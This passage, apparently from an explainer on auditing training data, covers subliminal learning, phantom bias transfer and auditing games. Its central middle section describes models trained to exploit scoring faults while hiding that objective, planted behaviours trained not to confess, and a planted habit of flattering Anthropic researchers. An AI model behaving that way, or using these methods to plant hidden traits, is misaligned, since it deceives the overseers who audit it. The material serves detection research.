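| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |

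Politics was more than ten times as common as Midjourney prompts but matched no direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that having data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the base model already wrote about politics in much the same way, leaving fine-tuning little to change.

The comparison is rough because the shares come from samples of 3,000 examples, so 0.10% is only three. Also, a direction counted as political only if its description, of at most ten words, contained a word beginning with "politi". Still, an auditor with only the counts would have expected politics to have a much larger effect than Midjourney.

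Counts of names have a similar limitation. He et al. found that OLMo 2 recognised that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general, the models recognised a fact more often when the common name came before the rare one. Counting how often two names appear together would not predict this difference.

### Traits that reading the data does not reveal

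In subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers, then fine-tune a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's.

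In one test, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though someone reading all 10,000 examples would have found only numbers.

The effect is fragile and depends on how the developer trains and uses the model. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. When they left out the system prompt used in training, only 12.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. Nobody could therefore determine from the data alone whether it would pass on a trait.

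Subliminal learning also works with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model was trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for one animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. This effect has been shown only when the teacher and student are the same model.

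A related method, phantom transfer, can pass a bias between different model families. The teacher answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the subject of the bias. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) found that traces of the bias remain in the dataset as a whole, even if no single example reveals it. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the average for unbiased models' answers to the same prompt, and average the differences over the dataset. They then list the 20 terms closest to the result from a vocabulary of about 780.

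With an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison, the list contained a term related to the true bias for 97% of datasets and a term related to any given other bias for 7%. When the teacher model was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%. The terms often indicated only a general category, such as religion instead of Catholicism. The test was also fairly easy, because every example in a dataset came from a teacher with the same single bias.

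Questioning the trained model may be simpler. An auditor who used the right system prompt and asked the student for its favourite animal a hundred times would probably notice how often it named wolves, but the auditor would first have to think of asking about animals.

### Auditing with and without the data

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which one team trained a language model to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, with different levels of access, then tried to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data and that the team without this access failed.

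This is good evidence that the data helped, but one team is too few to measure how much. The teams may also have differed in skill or in the other resources they had.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test without access to the training data. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tool used a second language model to write varied openings, which the target model continued without a chat template. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%.

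The improvement depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The tool succeeded 83–87% of the time on models fine-tuned on documents describing the behaviour. On models fine-tuned on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, so an auditor who finds nothing in such a model has little evidence that the behaviour is absent.

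One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool had the models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model. But when a behaviour was planted by example, half of the 6,000 training conversations demonstrated it, so an auditor with access to them could probably have found it by reading a few dozen.

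The table suggests where to start for each kind of fault.

| Suspected fault | Where to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A particular subject is missing | Search the corpus | Misses other wordings and anything the captions leave out |
| Something unknown is missing | Compare word or concept frequencies with another collection | Requires a similar collection |
| Two things appear together in labelled photographs | Rank the photographs by feature | Covers only features the classifier uses |
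| Fine-tuning planted a behaviour | Read the fine-tuning data, or sample with many varied prompts if it is closed | Samples may not show the behaviour |
| Harmless-looking data passed on a trait | Question the trained model | The auditor has to ask about the right trait |

### Confirming a suspected gap

People usually notice a possible gap because something is missing from the model's samples. The checks below are ordered roughly by the effort they take, and the first two require only access to the model.

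1. Repeat the test with new prompts and settings. It helps to have another model write the prompts. In AuditBench, three extra ways of sampling brought no improvement when the agent wrote the inputs itself, but raised its success rate to 52–58% when a second model wrote them.
2. Ask for the missing thing directly, and ask for something similar as a control. If the model fails at both, it may simply have trouble with that kind of request.
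3. Compare models trained on the same data. If only one of them omits the content, it is probably a dropped mode. A model trained on different data is also useful, because it shows whether the request is hard for models in general.
4. Search the corpus, or a public stand-in if the corpus is closed. Look at a random sample of the matches as well as counting them.
5. Add or remove examples and train the model again. As a control, train another version with the same number of unrelated examples.

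A failed direct request does not prove that the data lacked the content. Zhong and Raghunathan examined Zephyr-RMU, a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. They recovered 77% of its original score on a biology test by changing its internal activity while it ran, so the model still contained knowledge that it no longer produced when asked.

Xu and colleagues offer a free search of the Pile, three web crawls from early 2025, and another large web corpus. Public stand-ins for a model's training data can show how common something is on the web, but not what the developer filtered out. For example, searching unfiltered web pages would not have revealed that C4 lacks offensive words. Stand-ins from the same source can also differ greatly. C4 and mC4-en both come from the Common Crawl web archive, yet C4's documents make up only 0.04% of mC4-en. Elazar and colleagues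 suspect that formatting differences explain this.

Only the last check tests whether the gap caused the omission. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, but there are cheaper ways to run this check. Wang and colleagues retrained just the final layer of their classifiers on photographs with weak spurious cues, which reduced the differences in accuracy at little cost. An auditor could also train a small model from scratch, though it might miss rare content that a larger one would learn.

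### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company trains an image generator on its own captioned photographs and asks an auditor to examine it. The auditor generates 300 pictures of "a dumbbell", and every one includes an arm. By the 3/n rule, dumbbells without an arm make up at most about 1% of the model's output for that prompt.

The auditor tries five new prompts with weaker guidance and generates 1,000 more pictures. Six show a dumbbell without an arm, so the model can produce such pictures but rarely does.

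Next, the auditor requests "a dumbbell on the floor with nobody in the picture". Only 30 of 200 pictures are correct, compared with 160 of 200 when the auditor replaces "dumbbell" with "kettlebell". The model can evidently follow this kind of request, so the problem seems specific to dumbbells.

The company has a second generator with a different design, trained on the same photographs. It draws the dumbbell correctly in 24 of 200 pictures, while a public model trained on other data does so in 150. This makes a shortage in the company's photographs much more likely.

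A search finds 4,000 photographs with "dumbbell" in the caption. The auditor checks a random sample of 400 and finds eight (2%) without an arm, which suggests about 80 in all, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 155. A search by visual similarity finds another 40 that the first search missed, with captions such as "home gym equipment". Among the kettlebell photographs, 45% show no arm.

Finally, the company trains two new versions of the generator, one on 600 extra photographs of dumbbells without an arm and the other on 600 extra photographs of dumbbells with an arm. The first version gets 140 of 200 pictures right, and the second gets 32. Since both versions received the same number of extra photographs, the first did better because its photographs showed dumbbells without an arm.

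The auditor can report that the corpus has very few photographs of dumbbells without an arm and that this shortage causes most of the failures. It would be wrong to report that the model was trained on none, since the corpus has about 120. If the corpus had been closed, the auditor would have had to stop after comparing the models and could have reported only that a shortage was likely.
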